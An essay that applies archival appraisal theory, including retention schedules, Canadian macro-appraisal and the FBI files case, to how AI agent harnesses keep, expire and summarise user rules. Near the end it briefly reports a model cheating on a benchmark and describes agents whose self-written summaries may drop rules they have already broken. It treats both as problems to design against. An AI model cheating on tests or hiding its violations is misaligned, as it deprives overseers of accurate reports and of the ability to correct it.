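Discarding whatever is oldest or has gone unused the longest works badly for constraints. Software often does this when it runs out of space, and people may be tempted to do the same with rules that have no known end date.

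A constraint doesn't weaken with age, whereas a help desk ticket usually loses value because people rarely ask about old ones. Users tend to give the rules for a whole job at the start, so an agent that discarded the oldest entries first would lose some of its most general rules. Age is a better reason to check a rule than to drop it. Once a retention schedule is ten years old, US agencies must review it every five years, and it stays in force in the meantime.

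Lack of use is also weak evidence that a rule has become unnecessary. Suppose a user forbids an agent to send the payroll file outside the company, and on any given day there is a 1% chance that the ban will matter. The chance that it won't matter for 30 days is 0.99^30, or about 74%. If the ban had become pointless, the chance would be 100%. Someone who started with even odds that the ban was pointless should raise that estimate only to 57% after 30 days without it mattering. Keeping the ban takes up perhaps 70 tokens, while dropping it could expose everyone's salary.

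The count is also unreliable. A harness can count how often an agent mentions a rule or looks it up, but a ban may work so well that the agent never considers the forbidden act. *When Instructions Change* (2026) examines how models keep track of instructions that users add, change and withdraw, and it faces the same difficulty. Its measure of how much inactive instructions still influence a model excludes those that only require something to be absent, because nobody can observe whether the model is following them. These made up 37.8% of all inactive entries. If a user lifts a ban on bullet points and the next answer has none, the model may still be obeying the ban, or it may have had nothing to list.

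Gamage also warns that an audit log can look normal to operators after a prohibition has failed, because obeying a requirement often leaves log entries and obeying a prohibition doesn't. A check that runs before each of the agent's tool calls would help, because it could record every action it blocked. Frequent blocks would be good evidence that a rule was still needed, but an absence of blocks would be ambiguous.

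### Keeping what a rule replaced

In *Memory of Memory*, Qin and Lu (2026) argue that when a new rule replaces an old one, an agent should keep one current value for each item and link it to the value it replaced. Suppose a client's budget is $30,000, a message raises it to $50,000, and a week later the user says the increase was a mistake. Overwriting the old entry is the simplest procedure, but it would have erased the $30,000. Keeping every figure without links would have preserved the $30,000, but not the fact that the $50,000 replaced it.

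They tested this with 140 cases in which a mistaken update changed a household object's known location and a later message withdrew the update without repeating the original location. Their system, P-Mem, restored the original location every time when it kept replaced values, and never when it deleted them. The second result was almost inevitable, since the location existed nowhere else. Graphiti, an existing memory system, is a more useful comparison. It kept the old location in every case but never restored it, because it has no operation for reopening a replaced value. A model that searched the stored messages found the right location in 97.9% of cases when the withdrawal came immediately, and in 92.0% when 32 other events came first.

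The model that searched messages did worse when an object's location changed repeatedly. After one change, both methods gave the current location every time. After eight, P-Mem was still always right, but the searching model was right only 25% of the time. It had nearly all the relevant messages but received them in order of similarity to the question. When it received the same object's messages in chronological order, its accuracy rose to 94.3%.

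The results above all came from short template sentences and a small model, Qwen3-4B. On more natural conversations, answering from P-Mem's stored values was correct 52.6% of the time, compared with 69.2% for reading the retrieved messages, because P-Mem missed updates that people mentioned in passing. The study was also about facts, not constraints, but it still supports keeping both a structured list of current rules and the transcript the rules came from.

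The agent may also need an explicit notice that a rule has ended. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) found that a model of about 8 billion parameters resumed following withdrawn requirements in programming tasks, much more often when there were many requirements. Keeping a ledger of current requirements eliminated these relapses in the test. Even a one-sentence note that a requirement had been withdrawn, which the researchers call a tombstone, clearly reduced them. The researchers tested only one kind of programming task, over at most eight turns, and stronger models seem to have less trouble.

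### A sample schedule for constraints

Existing tools for storing constraints don't always record when a rule ends. In an example from Shen and colleagues, a user asks an agent to delete a data file but to back it up first. The stored entry has no field for an end condition. The backup rule doesn't need one, because it no longer applies once the file is deleted. But a ban on emailing the press, stored in the same format, would remain indefinitely.

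This invented schedule applies the archival ideas above to eight classes of instruction. The operator is the company that runs the agent.

| Class and example | Start | End | Who may end it | What is kept afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's rule: "Never reveal customer data" | Deployment | Operator replaces or withdraws it | Operator | Old wording and dates in the log |
| Standing ban: "Never email the press" | User states it | Explicit withdrawal | The user or a successor in the same role | A tombstone while the agent can reach any copy of the ban; wording in the log |
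| Approval rule: "Delete nothing until I confirm" | User states it | Confirmation, for the acts it covers | The person named in the rule | The confirmation until the agent has acted on it, then a log entry |
| Dated limit: "Leave the calendar alone today" | User states it | A stored date, time and time zone | Nobody needs to; the user may change the date | Log entry |
| Task limit: "Use only 2025 figures in this report" | Task begins | User accepts the finished work | The user | Log entry |
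| Conditional limit: "Stay off the server during the audit" | Condition begins | Notice that the condition is over | The user, or a source the user has named | The notice, in the log |
| Permission: "Archive newsletters without asking" | User grants it | Withdrawal, or the end of the task if the user set no other term | The user, or anyone entitled to forbid the act | Any withdrawal while the agent can reach a copy of the permission |
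| Unclassified instruction | User states it | None until somebody assigns a class | The user | Depends on the class |

In doubtful cases, this schedule lets restrictions continue and permissions lapse, because an outdated permission is more dangerous than an outdated restriction. Some restrictions should still expire, because an agent with many outdated rules would be of little use, and its user would soon stop reading its questions.

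#### "Until I confirm"

Suppose the agent lists 40 old newsletters and asks whether to delete them, and the mailbox's owner answers "yes". That answer confirms those 40 deletions, and the rule still protects everything else. An owner who also wants to approve all later batches has to say so once. If the owner writes "keep going" after a compaction, without having seen a list, that message doesn't confirm any deletions.

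The owner might also never answer. The National Archives warns against scheduling records for destruction when an office or programme closes, because agencies may keep them much longer than necessary. An approval rule can also last too long, but here that is acceptable. The agent can send a reminder that 40 newsletters are waiting, but it should not treat a week of silence as consent.

#### Two conflicting rules

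If two US disposition authorities cover the same records, the more recent one applies. A new item in the General Records Schedules also outranks an agency's own schedule, unless the agency gets approval to keep using its schedule.

An agent needs to recognize both replacements and exceptions. If a user says "email the supplier only on Fridays" and later changes the day to Monday, the new instruction replaces the old one. If the user then says "send the supplier this invoice now", that is an exception for one email, and the Monday rule still applies afterwards.

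Always following the latest instruction is unsafe when instructions come from different people, because anyone could cancel anyone else's rule. If the finance manager forbids payments above $5,000 and a project manager then tells the agent to pay $8,000, the agent would pay. The scenarios in *When Instructions Change* include some instructions with the highest priority, which a user can't override or revoke. The spending limit may well deserve that status.

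If the agent doesn't know who has the final say, it should keep both instructions and mark them as conflicting. P-Mem can do this with facts. In 140 cases with two contradictory reports, Qin and Lu found that it flagged the conflict every time. After a later message settled the matter, it gave the right answer in 97.9% of cases, compared with 57.1% for a model that searched the stored messages. Until a conflict is settled, P-Mem uses the earlier value. That may be good enough for the location of a meeting, but with constraints the agent should follow the stricter instruction, whichever came first, and ask which one applies.

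Sometimes neither instruction is stricter than the other. "Answer every customer within an hour" and "send nothing I haven't read" conflict whenever the user is away for two hours. Waiting is usually safer, because the agent can still send a late reply but can't take back one it has sent.

#### A rule whose author has left

In March, an IT manager tells an agent to leave an old folder alone "until I've checked it". The manager leaves the company in June without checking it, so the event that was supposed to end the rule can no longer happen.

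The rule should stay in force after the manager is replaced, because the manager made it on behalf of the company. Under the National Archives guidance, agencies should keep records that help officials "and their successors in office", and the agent's entry should similarly name the role as well as the person. The new IT manager can then check the folder and lift the rule. When an existing US agency takes over functions from another, it has a year to submit a new schedule for the records. An agent could set a much shorter deadline for asking the new manager about each of the old manager's rules.

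When one manager replaces another, the agent shouldn't transfer all of the former manager's rules to the successor. Permissions from the former manager should lapse until the successor renews them. Other rules may have been personal, such as "copy me in on every order". If the former manager's mail now goes to a private address, an agent still following that rule would send copies of the company's orders to an outsider.

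## Macro-appraisal: judging functions before documents

A retention schedule assigns each instruction to a class, so somebody has to read the instruction first. Government archivists often can't read everything they must decide on. Bailey reports in *From the Top Down* that in 1994 the branch that ran Canada's pensions and family benefits submitted 45 kilometres of files for appraisal. In macro-appraisal, archivists instead start by ranking the functions of government and the offices that perform them, and then read only enough documents to check the ranking.

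### Too many files and a moving standard

In *Society and the Formation of a Documentary Heritage*, the West German archivist Hans Booms (1972) cited estimates that available information was doubling in eight years, then five, then three. By then, 95% of it was supposedly too much for any one person to take in.

Archivists who did find time to read also needed a standard to judge by, and they usually asked what historians would want. German archivists complained as early as 1901 that historians kept changing direction. Some tried to predict future research instead, which Booms dismissed as speculation. In 1975 the American archivist Gerald Ham warned, in a passage Bailey quotes, that archivists might remain "a weathervane moved by the changing winds of historiography".

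The standard also depends on who the researchers are. Roberts's *One Size Fits All?* describes how South African archivists reconsidered appraisal after apartheid. They could no longer accept a policy based on users' needs, because in practice that had meant the needs of Afrikaner historians and the old establishment. In 1996 a review committee recommended macro-appraisal instead.

In Canada the problem was more practical. Until 1991 the National Archives appraised whatever departments chose to submit. Bailey, who worked there, recalls that they mostly sent bulky case files that were filling up storerooms. Departments looked after their important policy files themselves, so they had no reason to submit them. One archivist might have twenty schedules waiting while a colleague had none. A 1987 law doubled the number of agencies that needed the archives' permission to destroy records.

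### Booms and the values of the time

Booms thought archivists should adopt the values of the society that produced the records, rather than their own or those of future historians. His procedure has four steps:

1. Take one area of responsibility, such as a town or an industry, over a fairly short period.
2. Study the opinions people published at the time, and compare what they expected with what happened and what nobody did.
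3. Discount the excitements of the day, and list the events and developments that mattered in a documentation plan.
4. Keep the sources that document them.

His main reason was that destruction is irreversible, so the standard for deciding what to destroy should stay constant. Historians' interests keep changing, but what people thought important in 1925 is now fixed.

Booms required that public opinion had been free to develop, which distinguishes his plan from East Germany's officially approved list of 500 events. But Menne-Haritz objected that the list requires the results of research before archivists have prepared the sources, and this objection applies to Booms's plan too. Published opinion also overrepresents people who could get published.

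Macro-appraisal draws on Booms, but he argued against ranking records by the function of the body that created them. Georg Wilhelm Sante had proposed this at a conference in 1957, and Wilhelm Rohr had turned the proposal into a hierarchy that ran from the constitutional bodies and the foreign office down to subordinate agencies, whose records would usually not survive. Booms objected that this measured the value of records by the state's own ranking of its offices. He also pointed out that East Germany's official principles of 1965 contained much the same hierarchy under a Marxist heading. He wanted archivists to judge records by subject, whichever office they came from.

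The Canadians agreed with him that value comes from society, but their method, according to the Society of American Archivists' glossary, looks for it in the dealings between citizens and the state, which archivists study function by function.

### Samuels and the move from topics to functions

In 1986 Helen Samuels, an archivist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed the documentation strategy because she saw that modern institutions are too entangled to appraise one at a time. In this strategy, archivists, users and the people who create records choose an issue, activity or region, examine what documentation exists, and agree which institution will keep what. One model exercise covered the computer industry along Boston's ring road.

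The strategy's weak point was the choice of topic. Bailey reports that David Bearman complained that the strategy had no method for choosing topics and needed too much labour. The Canadian archivist Terry Cook expected topics to overlap, so that archivists would duplicate research, and thought people would always dispute the choice.

Samuels then added an analysis of functions in her book *Varsity Letters* (1992), which divides a university's work into seven functions: granting degrees, conveying knowledge, helping students develop socially, doing research, keeping the institution running, serving the public and promoting culture. Archivists had usually started with an office and asked what its function was, whereas Samuels started with the function and asked where it happened. For example, a university conveys knowledge in lecture halls, laboratories and libraries, and no single office has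 the records of all of them. Bailey complains that Samuels doesn't explain how she arrived at these seven functions.

### Cook's theory

Cook's essay *Mind over Matter* (1992), which Bailey quotes at length, shifts the archivist's attention from records to the circumstances that produce them. Cook called the approach of Schellenberg and his successors "taxonomic", because archivists drew up a list of values, such as evidential and informational, and searched the records for them. Bailey had used this method and found that almost every record passed. Every document is evidence of some action and gives somebody information, so it was always easier to recommend keeping a file than destroying it.

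Cook proposed looking at the interaction between the programme (what the state intends), the agency that carries it out, and the citizen. In a disability pension scheme, the programme is the law and policy on who qualifies. The agency consists of offices with their own habits and biases. The citizen applies, and perhaps appeals. A routine approval adds little to what the policy already shows, but an appeal shows where the policy conflicted with a person's circumstances. Eastwood's *Reflections on the Goal of Archival Appraisal in Democratic Societies* summarises Cook's view as holding that evidence is worth more when results depart from intentions and when citizens voice opinions instead of just receiving a service. Cook thought the same analysis would work for a business and its clients.

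In *Macroappraisal in Theory and Practice*, Cook (2006), who calls himself the method's principal architect, traces how its theory and strategy changed during its first decade in Canada. According to Library and Archives Canada's *A brief history of the LAC macroappraisal methodology for government records*, the archives introduced macroappraisal in 1991 and began revising it in 1997. The revised version governed all appraisal of federal records from 2001 to 2012, and the institution still uses a modernised form.

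### The Canadian method, step by step

The ranking of whole institutions comes from the 1991 plan, which Bailey describes. The later steps are in Cook's official guidelines, *Appraisal Methodology* (2001).

1. Rank the institutions. The National Archives sorted 156 federal bodies into four priority groups. The criteria included the laws each body was responsible for, its budget, staff and clients, whether it led other agencies in its field, and gaps in what the archives already held.
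2. Rank the functions inside each institution, and find the office with the main responsibility for each one. Archivists work this out from laws, budgets, annual reports, press coverage and interviews with staff.
3. Examine how the public deals with each function. Do the procedures let people put their own view on file, or do they only record that an official applied a rule? Does the programme work the way its managers describe it?
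4. Write down a hypothesis about which functions matter most, where the critical records are, and how many of them would be enough.
5. Test the hypothesis on the records by spot-checking, from the top down. The archivist starts with publications and policy files, then looks for duplicates in central and partner agencies. After that come essential records such as land registers, then databases, then procedure manuals. Case files come last, first as a whole series and then as individual exceptions.
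6. Consider records that the ranking leaves out, such as those that a law requires the archives to keep, or observations of wildlife that nobody else has.

The aim of macro-appraisal is to keep "sufficient evidence", not all possible evidence. The National Capital Commission once took land from 1,000 front yards to widen a road. The project produced over 100 metres of case files and one thick file summarising each owner's situation and compensation. Under the guidelines, the archives would normally take only the summary file.

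### PIVOT, which left out the reading

The Dutch national archives developed a similar method around the same time in a project called PIVOT. Cook (1999) quotes the project's reasoning that the traditional principles mostly preserve information about administrative processes, so archivists should judge information by its "role in government activities and tasks".

As Bailey describes it, PIVOT's archivists inventory the government's functions, tasks and processes, then rank the acts that produce records and select among them. Granting a permit would be one such act. The archives then receives all the records of the selected acts, and archivists do not examine those records at any step.

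Richard Brown, a colleague of Bailey's, objected that PIVOT applied mainly to policy records and reduced archival value to evidential value. Bailey agreed with him because, in each of four appraisals of health and welfare records, reading the documents changed the original hypothesis to some extent. This table shows three of the hypotheses.

| Records | Hypothesis before reading | After reading |
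|---|---|---|
| Benefit payment databases | Valuable enough to keep, at least as samples | A policy division already held the useful statistics, so the archives took no data |
| Medical research grant files | Not the best records, and suitable for sampling | Correct, but all files on distinguished scientists and special research networks were worth keeping |
| Drug evaluation files, 14 kilometres of them | Potentially of very high value | Important for the agency's work, but not worth keeping in full |

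Four appraisals are a small sample, and all were by one archivist who believed in checking the records. Still, in two of these three cases the records were less valuable than hypothesized, and an archive that didn't check would have kept them.

### The argument and its weak points

The case for macro-appraisal rests on five premises:

1. There are far more records than archivists can read before they have to choose.
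2. Records are products of functions, so the nature of a function limits what its records can show.
3. Archivists can learn what the functions are from a much smaller body of material than the records themselves.
4. Archivists can tell which functions matter most.
5. The best records of a function are usually in the office mainly responsible for it.

Archivists should therefore rank functions and offices first, and do their reading where the ranking points.

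Few archivists would dispute that records are voluminous and originate in functions, but the descriptions of those functions are less reliable. Annual reports and mandates give the official version, and under Cook's guidelines, archivists should look for differences between that version and daily practice. Even a correct description helps only if the archivist uses it. Bailey's research had identified the policy directorate as a source of key records in the benefits branch, but Bailey assumed that the databases were valuable too and examined them first. Several weeks later, Bailey realised that two of the directorate's divisions existed only to extract from those databases the statistics that anyone would want.

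Important records also turn up in minor offices. The branch that ran the Canada Assistance Plan, through which the federal government helped pay for provincial welfare, had about 270 of its department's 8,729 staff. It kept its files in order and had few storage problems, so under the old system the archives had acquired almost nothing from it. Archivists found it through macro-appraisal because the plan affected so many people. In this case, the objection counts more against Rohr's hierarchy than against Cook's.

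Macro-appraisal is harder to defend when a record has little to do with its office's function. The guidelines allow archivists to keep such records if they can make a very strong argument for them. But archivists have to find a record before they can argue for it, and in a low-ranking office, finding it is largely a matter of luck.

The ranking also reflects the values of whoever draws it up. Eastwood, in *How Goes it with Appraisal?*, argues that choosing records by the importance of their creator only raises the further question "in relation to what?" Eastwood thinks nobody can derive the value of records for society as a whole from their properties "except as a matter of ideology". Roberts is more sympathetic to macro-appraisal but also calls the choice of society as the source of value "a matter of faith".

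This objection seems right. Budgets, laws and press coverage measure how important a function was to governments and newspapers, and choosing those measures was itself a judgment. But reading every document wouldn't remove the problem, because the reader would also be judging by their own values. A written ranking at least lets other people see the values and argue with them.

Before Cook, Schellenberg had told archivists to find out who made decisions and which functions were substantive so they could locate records with research value inside an agency. Cook ranked functions across the whole government and treated a function's importance as the reason for keeping its records. The two approaches can be hard to tell apart in practice. For example, Bailey's first report under the new method justified keeping some records by their function and others by their use to researchers.

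Much of what was new, then, was the order of work, and that made a difference. In 1979 an archivist appraised the Medical Research Council's grant files separately from its other records. Over the next sixteen years the archives received 332 metres of records from the council, of which about 300 were grant files. But the best evidence of how the council chose its projects was in its policy files, committee files and summary data.

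Even when the ranking was right, records clerks could not always apply the instructions based on it. Bailey once told a department to transfer every file that showed how it had worked out the payment process for the Canada Assistance Plan. The clerks replied that they would have to open and judge every file, which they weren't qualified to do, so Bailey had to give them file numbers instead. In another branch, one instruction was to transfer files from a particular labelled cabinet drawer. Bailey's *Turning Macro-appraisal Decisions into Archival Holdings* reports that a working group developed a method in 2003 for turning decisions about functions into usable instructions.

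### Ranking what an agent does

These archivists' criteria don't carry over directly to AI agents, whose functions have no budgets or laws of their own. Two other criteria seem more useful for judging a rule. One is whether anyone can undo an act the rule governs, because forgetting a rule is as harmful as whatever the agent then does. The other is whether the act affects people other than the user, because users have less right to accept risks for others than for themselves.

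Suppose a company that rents out flats has an agent running its office. The agent reads mail and files, sends messages, deletes old documents, buys supplies and repairs, and discloses tenant information to people entitled to it. The company can rank these functions before anyone gives the agent instructions.

| Rank | Function | Can anyone undo it? | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disclosing | No, because the recipient can't unlearn it | Tenants, who may not know that the agent exists |
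| 2 | Deleting | Only if there is a backup | The company, and tenants whose papers it holds |
| 3 | Sending | No, but a correction often limits the damage | The recipient and the company |
| 4 | Buying | Often, by cancelling or returning the order | Mostly the company |
| 5 | Reading | There is usually nothing to undo | Usually nobody |

The order depends on the setup. If deleted files stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, deleting belongs below sending. The order also depends on values, as Eastwood would expect, so a company close to bankruptcy might put buying first.

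The ranking also leaves out how often the agent performs each function. Suppose that once the agent forgets a rule, each relevant act has a 1% chance of breaking it. If the agent sends 50 messages a day, the chance of at least one violation on the first day is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. If it deletes files once a week, the chance is 1% in the first week. Rules about sending may therefore need as much protection as rules about deleting, even though each violation does less harm.

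An agent can also perform the same function with different tools. It can disclose a tenant's phone number in an email, through a shared folder, or on the order form for a new boiler. A company that ranked tools rather than functions would probably guard the email and overlook the order form. Following Samuels's advice, the company would start with the function and look for every place where it happens.

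With the ranking in place, the company can decide what to protect before reading any actual constraints:

- **Disclosing:** every instruction about who may know what, word for word, with the names of the people concerned.
- **Deleting:** every instruction that says what to keep or whose approval the agent needs.
- **Sending:** limits on recipients and timing, and any requirement that somebody see a message first.
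- **Buying:** spending limits, approved suppliers, and who may change either.
- **Reading:** nothing special. Instructions about where to look can go into the ordinary summary.

The next step in the Canadian method is to examine how citizens and the state interact. For an agent, the equivalent is its interactions with the user. Bailey looked for "hot spots" of disagreement. In an agent's transcript, these are where the user refuses a request, corrects the agent or tells it to stop. A reasonable hypothesis is that most of the important constraints are in the user's first message, in answers to requests for approval, and in whatever the user writes just after the agent has disclosed, deleted or sent something.

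This hypothesis avoids the problem that Bailey's clerks had. The harness already records who wrote each message and which tool ran before it, so it can find these places without interpreting the text. The rule "Keep the user's next message after any deletion" works like the label on the cabinet drawer, whereas "Keep anything about privacy" needs a model to judge what counts, and the model might get it wrong.

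The company should then test the hypothesis, which PIVOT's archivists would not have done. Somebody could read all the user's messages in twenty old sessions, mark the constraints, and count how many were outside the places the hypothesis predicted. If a third of them were, the hypothesis would need changing.

### A rule the ranking misses

Suppose the company is hiring a caretaker. The manager and a colleague, Priya, score the candidates separately so that neither influences the other. While the agent is tidying folders, the manager writes, "Don't open Priya's scores until I've sent mine."

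The instruction concerns reading, which ranks last. The harness gives it no special protection either, because it isn't in the first message and doesn't follow a refusal or a risky action, so the summariser drops it. The next day the manager asks for help with a borderline candidate. The agent opens the folder for background, sees that Priya gave the candidate four out of ten, and suggests a four.

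The manager's score has permanently lost its independence, and the candidate may lose a job over it, even though the agent hasn't deleted anything, bought anything or sent the scores to anyone. By the company's own two criteria, reading this file belongs near the top. The mistake was to apply the criteria to reading in general, when this file differed from the rest in a way that only the wording of the instruction shows.

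The Canadian guidelines provide for exceptional case files, but no archivist could read the benefits branch's nearly 50 million client files to find them all. A user's instructions to an agent are much shorter, and Wang and colleagues' extractor can process them in seconds. The premise that there is too much to read therefore holds for the emails and files an agent goes through, but mostly not for the messages that contain its constraints.

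A harness should therefore read every message from the user and use the ranking for doubtful cases. The extractor skips those cases, which is reasonable for a remark about where to look for supplies. But the harness should record any remark that might limit what the agent discloses or deletes, and ask the user what they meant.

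## Who may decide that a rule is forgotten

Somebody has to decide when a harness may drop a rule it has recorded. For government records, Schellenberg and Cook gave this kind of decision to archivists. The English archivist Sir Hilary Jenkinson thought that archivists should not make it and that only the office that created the records could properly destroy any of them.

### Jenkinson's objection

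Jenkinson cited an estimate that British records from the First World War were as bulky as everything the Public Record Office then held, according to *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal* (Tschan, 2002).

He valued records for what he called their impartiality. Officials write a letter to get something done, and their office files it in case someone needs it again. The letter may be dishonest, but nobody wrote or kept it to influence historians, so it is good evidence of how the office behaved. An archivist who later removes letters that look unimportant adds "an element of his personal judgment". Asking historians wouldn't help, because they would favour their own research, and nobody can predict what later historians will need.

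Throwing out what it no longer needs is part of an office's business. Jenkinson thought later generations might regret the loss but couldn't call it illegitimate, provided the office considered only its practical needs and not how history would see it. Late in his career he admitted that selection for research was inevitable, but he still didn't want archivists to do it. He called Schellenberg's ideas on selection "dangerous".

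The condition about practical needs is the weak point. Offices also destroy papers that embarrass them, and Jenkinson assigned nobody outside the office to check its reasons. An office that shreds evidence of its own misconduct may also be destroying the evidence that it broke his condition.

### Duranti's defence and the reply

Duranti (1994), in *The Concept of Appraisal and Archival Theory*, revived Jenkinson's argument and used it to criticize American practice. Duranti accepts routine selection during the course of business. In early Roman offices, summaries gradually replaced detailed papers and finished documents replaced drafts, without anyone judging which events mattered. This kind of reduction can even concentrate the meaning of what remains.

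Duranti objects to archivists who assign different values to documents and destroy the less valuable ones. Each document gets its meaning partly from its place among the others, so removing some because of their content changes how readers understand the rest. Ranking offices by their functions doesn't avoid the problem, because an archivist who keeps the records of an important office is assuming that their content is important too. Duranti wants archivists to leave officials' papers alone so that the papers will show the officials' biases.

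Boles and Greene (1996), in *Et Tu Schellenberg?*, doubt that officials are so unselfconscious. Presidents of countries and of small colleges write with history in mind, and officials purge unpleasant facts from the files. The theory depends on officials being too naive, too uninterested or too busy to shape their files.

Boles and Greene also find an inconsistency in Jenkinson, who worried that officials would destroy papers unreasonably and so wanted archivists to write regulations for them. They argue that telling someone what to destroy is the same as destroying it. That goes a little too far. Someone who writes a rule in advance, such as a retention schedule that is then approved, doesn't know which file will turn out to be embarrassing, whereas an official emptying a cabinet may know exactly. But whoever writes the rule still shares in the choice. An operator who writes a summariser's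 prompt has partly decided what an agent will forget, whichever model does the summarising.

The two sides also disagree about whether thinning a file harms it. Boles and Greene think modern records overlap so much that removing some usually makes the connections clearer, though they admit no evidence can settle this. The assumption is much less plausible for an agent's constraints, many of which exist in only one sentence.

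### The Grigg system

Britain adopted a compromise. A committee under Sir James Grigg reported in 1954 and proposed two reviews at fixed times:

1. About five years after a file goes out of active use, the department decides whether it still needs the file for its own work. If it doesn't, it destroys the file.
2. When the surviving files are about 25 years old, the department and the Public Record Office review them together, and this time they also consider research value.

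Duranti traces the system to Jenkinson's principle that selection should be impartial. The system assumes that files a department still needs are also likely to matter to researchers. That may often be true, but archivists at the second review can choose only from what the department kept at the first. The department would probably have already destroyed a file that was both embarrassing and useless to it.

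### The FBI files case

The FBI had a similar arrangement, and a lawsuit showed how it could fail. The bureau's field offices held the raw material of its investigations, such as surveillance logs, wiretap records and informants' exact words, and usually sent only summaries to headquarters. The US National Archives repeatedly agreed to let the FBI destroy field office files.

The approvals in this table come from Judge Harold Greene's 1980 opinion in *American Friends Service Committee v. Webster* and from Steinwall's history of the case, *Appraisal and the FBI Files Case* (1986).

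| Year | What the National Archives approved |
|---|---|
| 1945 | Destroying files from 1910 to 1938 at field offices that had closed |
| 1946 | Destroying all closed field office files |
| 1969 | A retention plan that again kept no field office files permanently |
| 1975 | Destroying field office files after ten years if, for example, nobody had been prosecuted |
| 1976 | Extending this to closed files with investigative reports |
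| 1977 | Destroying certain field office files after five years, and a schedule under which about 40% of headquarters files would go |

The National Archives relied on the FBI's assurance that headquarters had the same information. Judge Greene found that no archivist had seen an FBI file between 1946 and 1976. Steinwall reports that archivists examined a few files that the FBI had selected in 1945 and 1946. J. Edgar Hoover, the bureau's director until his death in 1972, let no outsider see raw files. A 1986 letter in *The Forum*, the correspondence pages of *American Archivist*, conceded that archivists had prepared the first retention plan for headquarters without examining any records at the FBI.

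It is unclear how much the FBI destroyed. Steinwall cites a National Archives official's testimony that the FBI destroyed about 710,000 cubic feet of field office material between October 1976 and September 1978. But a moratorium following a Senate resolution lasted until August 1977, and field offices could resume destroying files only that October. They still held an estimated 300,000 cubic feet in 1979, so for the figure to be right, they would have had to destroy about 70% of their files in roughly a year. That may have happened, but it is a reason to treat the figure with caution.

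The headquarters files turned out not to duplicate the field office files, which were typically four or five times as bulky. Field staff had instructions to forward everything important, and Judge Greene saw no reason to think they had disobeyed. But "important" meant useful to the FBI. A historian studying the investigation of Martin Luther King would have found only summaries and conclusions at headquarters. Evidence of how and for how long agents had watched him, and whether they had broken the rules, was far more likely to be in the field office files.

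The criteria for destruction could also hide misconduct without anyone intending it. One criterion was that a case had not led to a prosecution. The historian Athan Theoharis pointed out that the Justice Department had dropped an espionage case because the FBI had gathered evidence illegally, so the case file would have met that criterion. Other practices were plainly deliberate. Steinwall describes a 1966 memo on illegal break-ins, under which agents were to request permission in a document marked "Do Not File".

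In 1978, after criticism in the press and Congress, archivists compared 76 FBI field office files with the corresponding headquarters files. FBI staff had selected the files from categories the archivists chose. The archivists concluded that the field office files weren't worth keeping permanently.

Historians, journalists, campaign groups and people the FBI had investigated sued in June 1979, and Judge Greene ruled for them on 10 January 1980. Some archivists had testified that they could appraise the files without seeing any, which he found "wholly incredible". He ordered the FBI to stop destroying files until the court approved a new plan, and gave the National Archives and the FBI 90 days to submit one. According to the American Historical Association, the plan had to be based on "inspection of FBI files by trained archivists and historians". The FBI had already suspended all destruction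 except that of field office files on criminal cases, so the order's immediate effect was narrower than its terms.

The judge did not accept that the FBI was trying to hide misconduct. He thought the agencies more likely wanted to reduce the work of answering Freedom of Information Act requests, but that wasn't a lawful reason for destroying records either. He also refused to appoint a special master to oversee the files. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (1983), in its decision in *American Friends Service Committee v. Webster*, accepted that the FBI could summarise much of its data, but the summaries had to take account of historical research and the rights of the people concerned, "not just the FBI's immediate, operational needs".

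The new appraisal took far longer than 90 days. The National Archives and Records Service (1981) assigned 17 people to about 25 million case files in 214 classifications, most of them types of crime. At one minute per file, reading everything would have taken the team nearly 14 years, so they examined statistical samples. Bradsher (1988), in *The FBI Records Appraisal*, calls it the most extensive and expensive appraisal that federal archivists had carried out. The team submitted its report in November 1981. Judge Greene accepted the schedule in September 1986, according to a form from NARA, as the agency was later called.

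Sampling shows what a typical file in a classification contains, but it often misses exceptions. If one file in a thousand is exceptional, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of including none. Judge Greene had suggested keeping some classifications whole, keeping selected files from others, and destroying the rest only after archivists had inspected typical files.

Archivists drew different lessons from the case. Boles and Greene take it to show that American law rejects Jenkinson's trust in the creating office. A defender of Jenkinson could answer that the FBI broke his condition when it let information requests influence what it destroyed. Steinwall notes that the government's archivists had cited Schellenberg in their defence, and blames a tradition of putting the government's needs first.

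The case also weakens Duranti's distinction. The FBI routinely replaced detailed papers with summaries, which is the kind of selection she considers harmless, and this removed much of the evidence of how its agents had behaved. Outside approval didn't help, because the people giving it knew only what the FBI told them.

### An agent that summarises its own instructions

An agent that writes its own summaries also decides what to keep from its own records, so in effect it selects the rules that will bind it. If it leaves a user's rule out of a summary, it may stop following the rule. This is a more direct consequence than when an office loses its copy of a law, because the law still applies and other people have copies.

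Suppose a user tells an agent never to edit a client's contract template, and the agent has already edited it twice by mistake. The transcript now has the ban in one sentence and dozens of lines in which the agent treats the template as a file to work on. A summary meant to help the work continue could easily list the template under files in progress and omit the ban. As at the FBI, favouring what is useful for the job can be enough to hide a violation.

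Such transcripts exist. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on ProgramBench before its first compaction. A useful study would compare how often summaries keep rules the agent has already broken with how often they keep rules it has obeyed.

An outside summariser can have a different task, such as listing every limit the user has set. Wang and colleagues' extractor does nearly this, and it receives so little of the agent's own work that a long record of violations has little effect on what it extracts.

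But an outsider may know too little about the task. If the user writes "leave the other one as it is", a model that hasn't followed the work may not know which template the user means. A different model may also be worse at summarising. In Chen's crossing experiment, GLM broke the policy far more often with DeepSeek's summaries than with its own. Using a second model also adds cost, and if it belongs to another company, that company receives the user's messages too.

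Taking the choice of constraints away from the agent seems worthwhile, but the agent should still write the rest of the summary. It usually knows best how far the work has got, and it can often recover from a mistake about that by checking the files. Whoever selects the constraints should work from the user's original messages. A separate model that sees only the agent's account of them is in the same position as the archivists who approved the FBI's requests. If the agent chooses which messages to show, the check has the same flaw as the 1978 review. The agent should be able to suggest entries and explain unclear ones, but not remove any.

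### Dividing the work between user, model and software

*Research-Native by Construction* (IdeaHorizon Team, 2026) describes AFS, a research agent that divides this work three ways. AFS runs scientific projects that last tens of hours, and its memory file has a section for the project's goals and rules.

1. The user has authority over the goals and rules.
2. The model words each entry and cites the part of the user's messages it came from.
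3. Software checks that the cited words really appear in the user's messages from that session.

Suppose the user writes, "Don't publish any figure we haven't reproduced." The model can shorten this to "Publish only reproduced figures" and cite the original sentence. The software would reject an entry that cited a sentence the user never wrote. It would also reject an entry that cited an instruction in a stranger's email, unless the user had pasted the email into a message.

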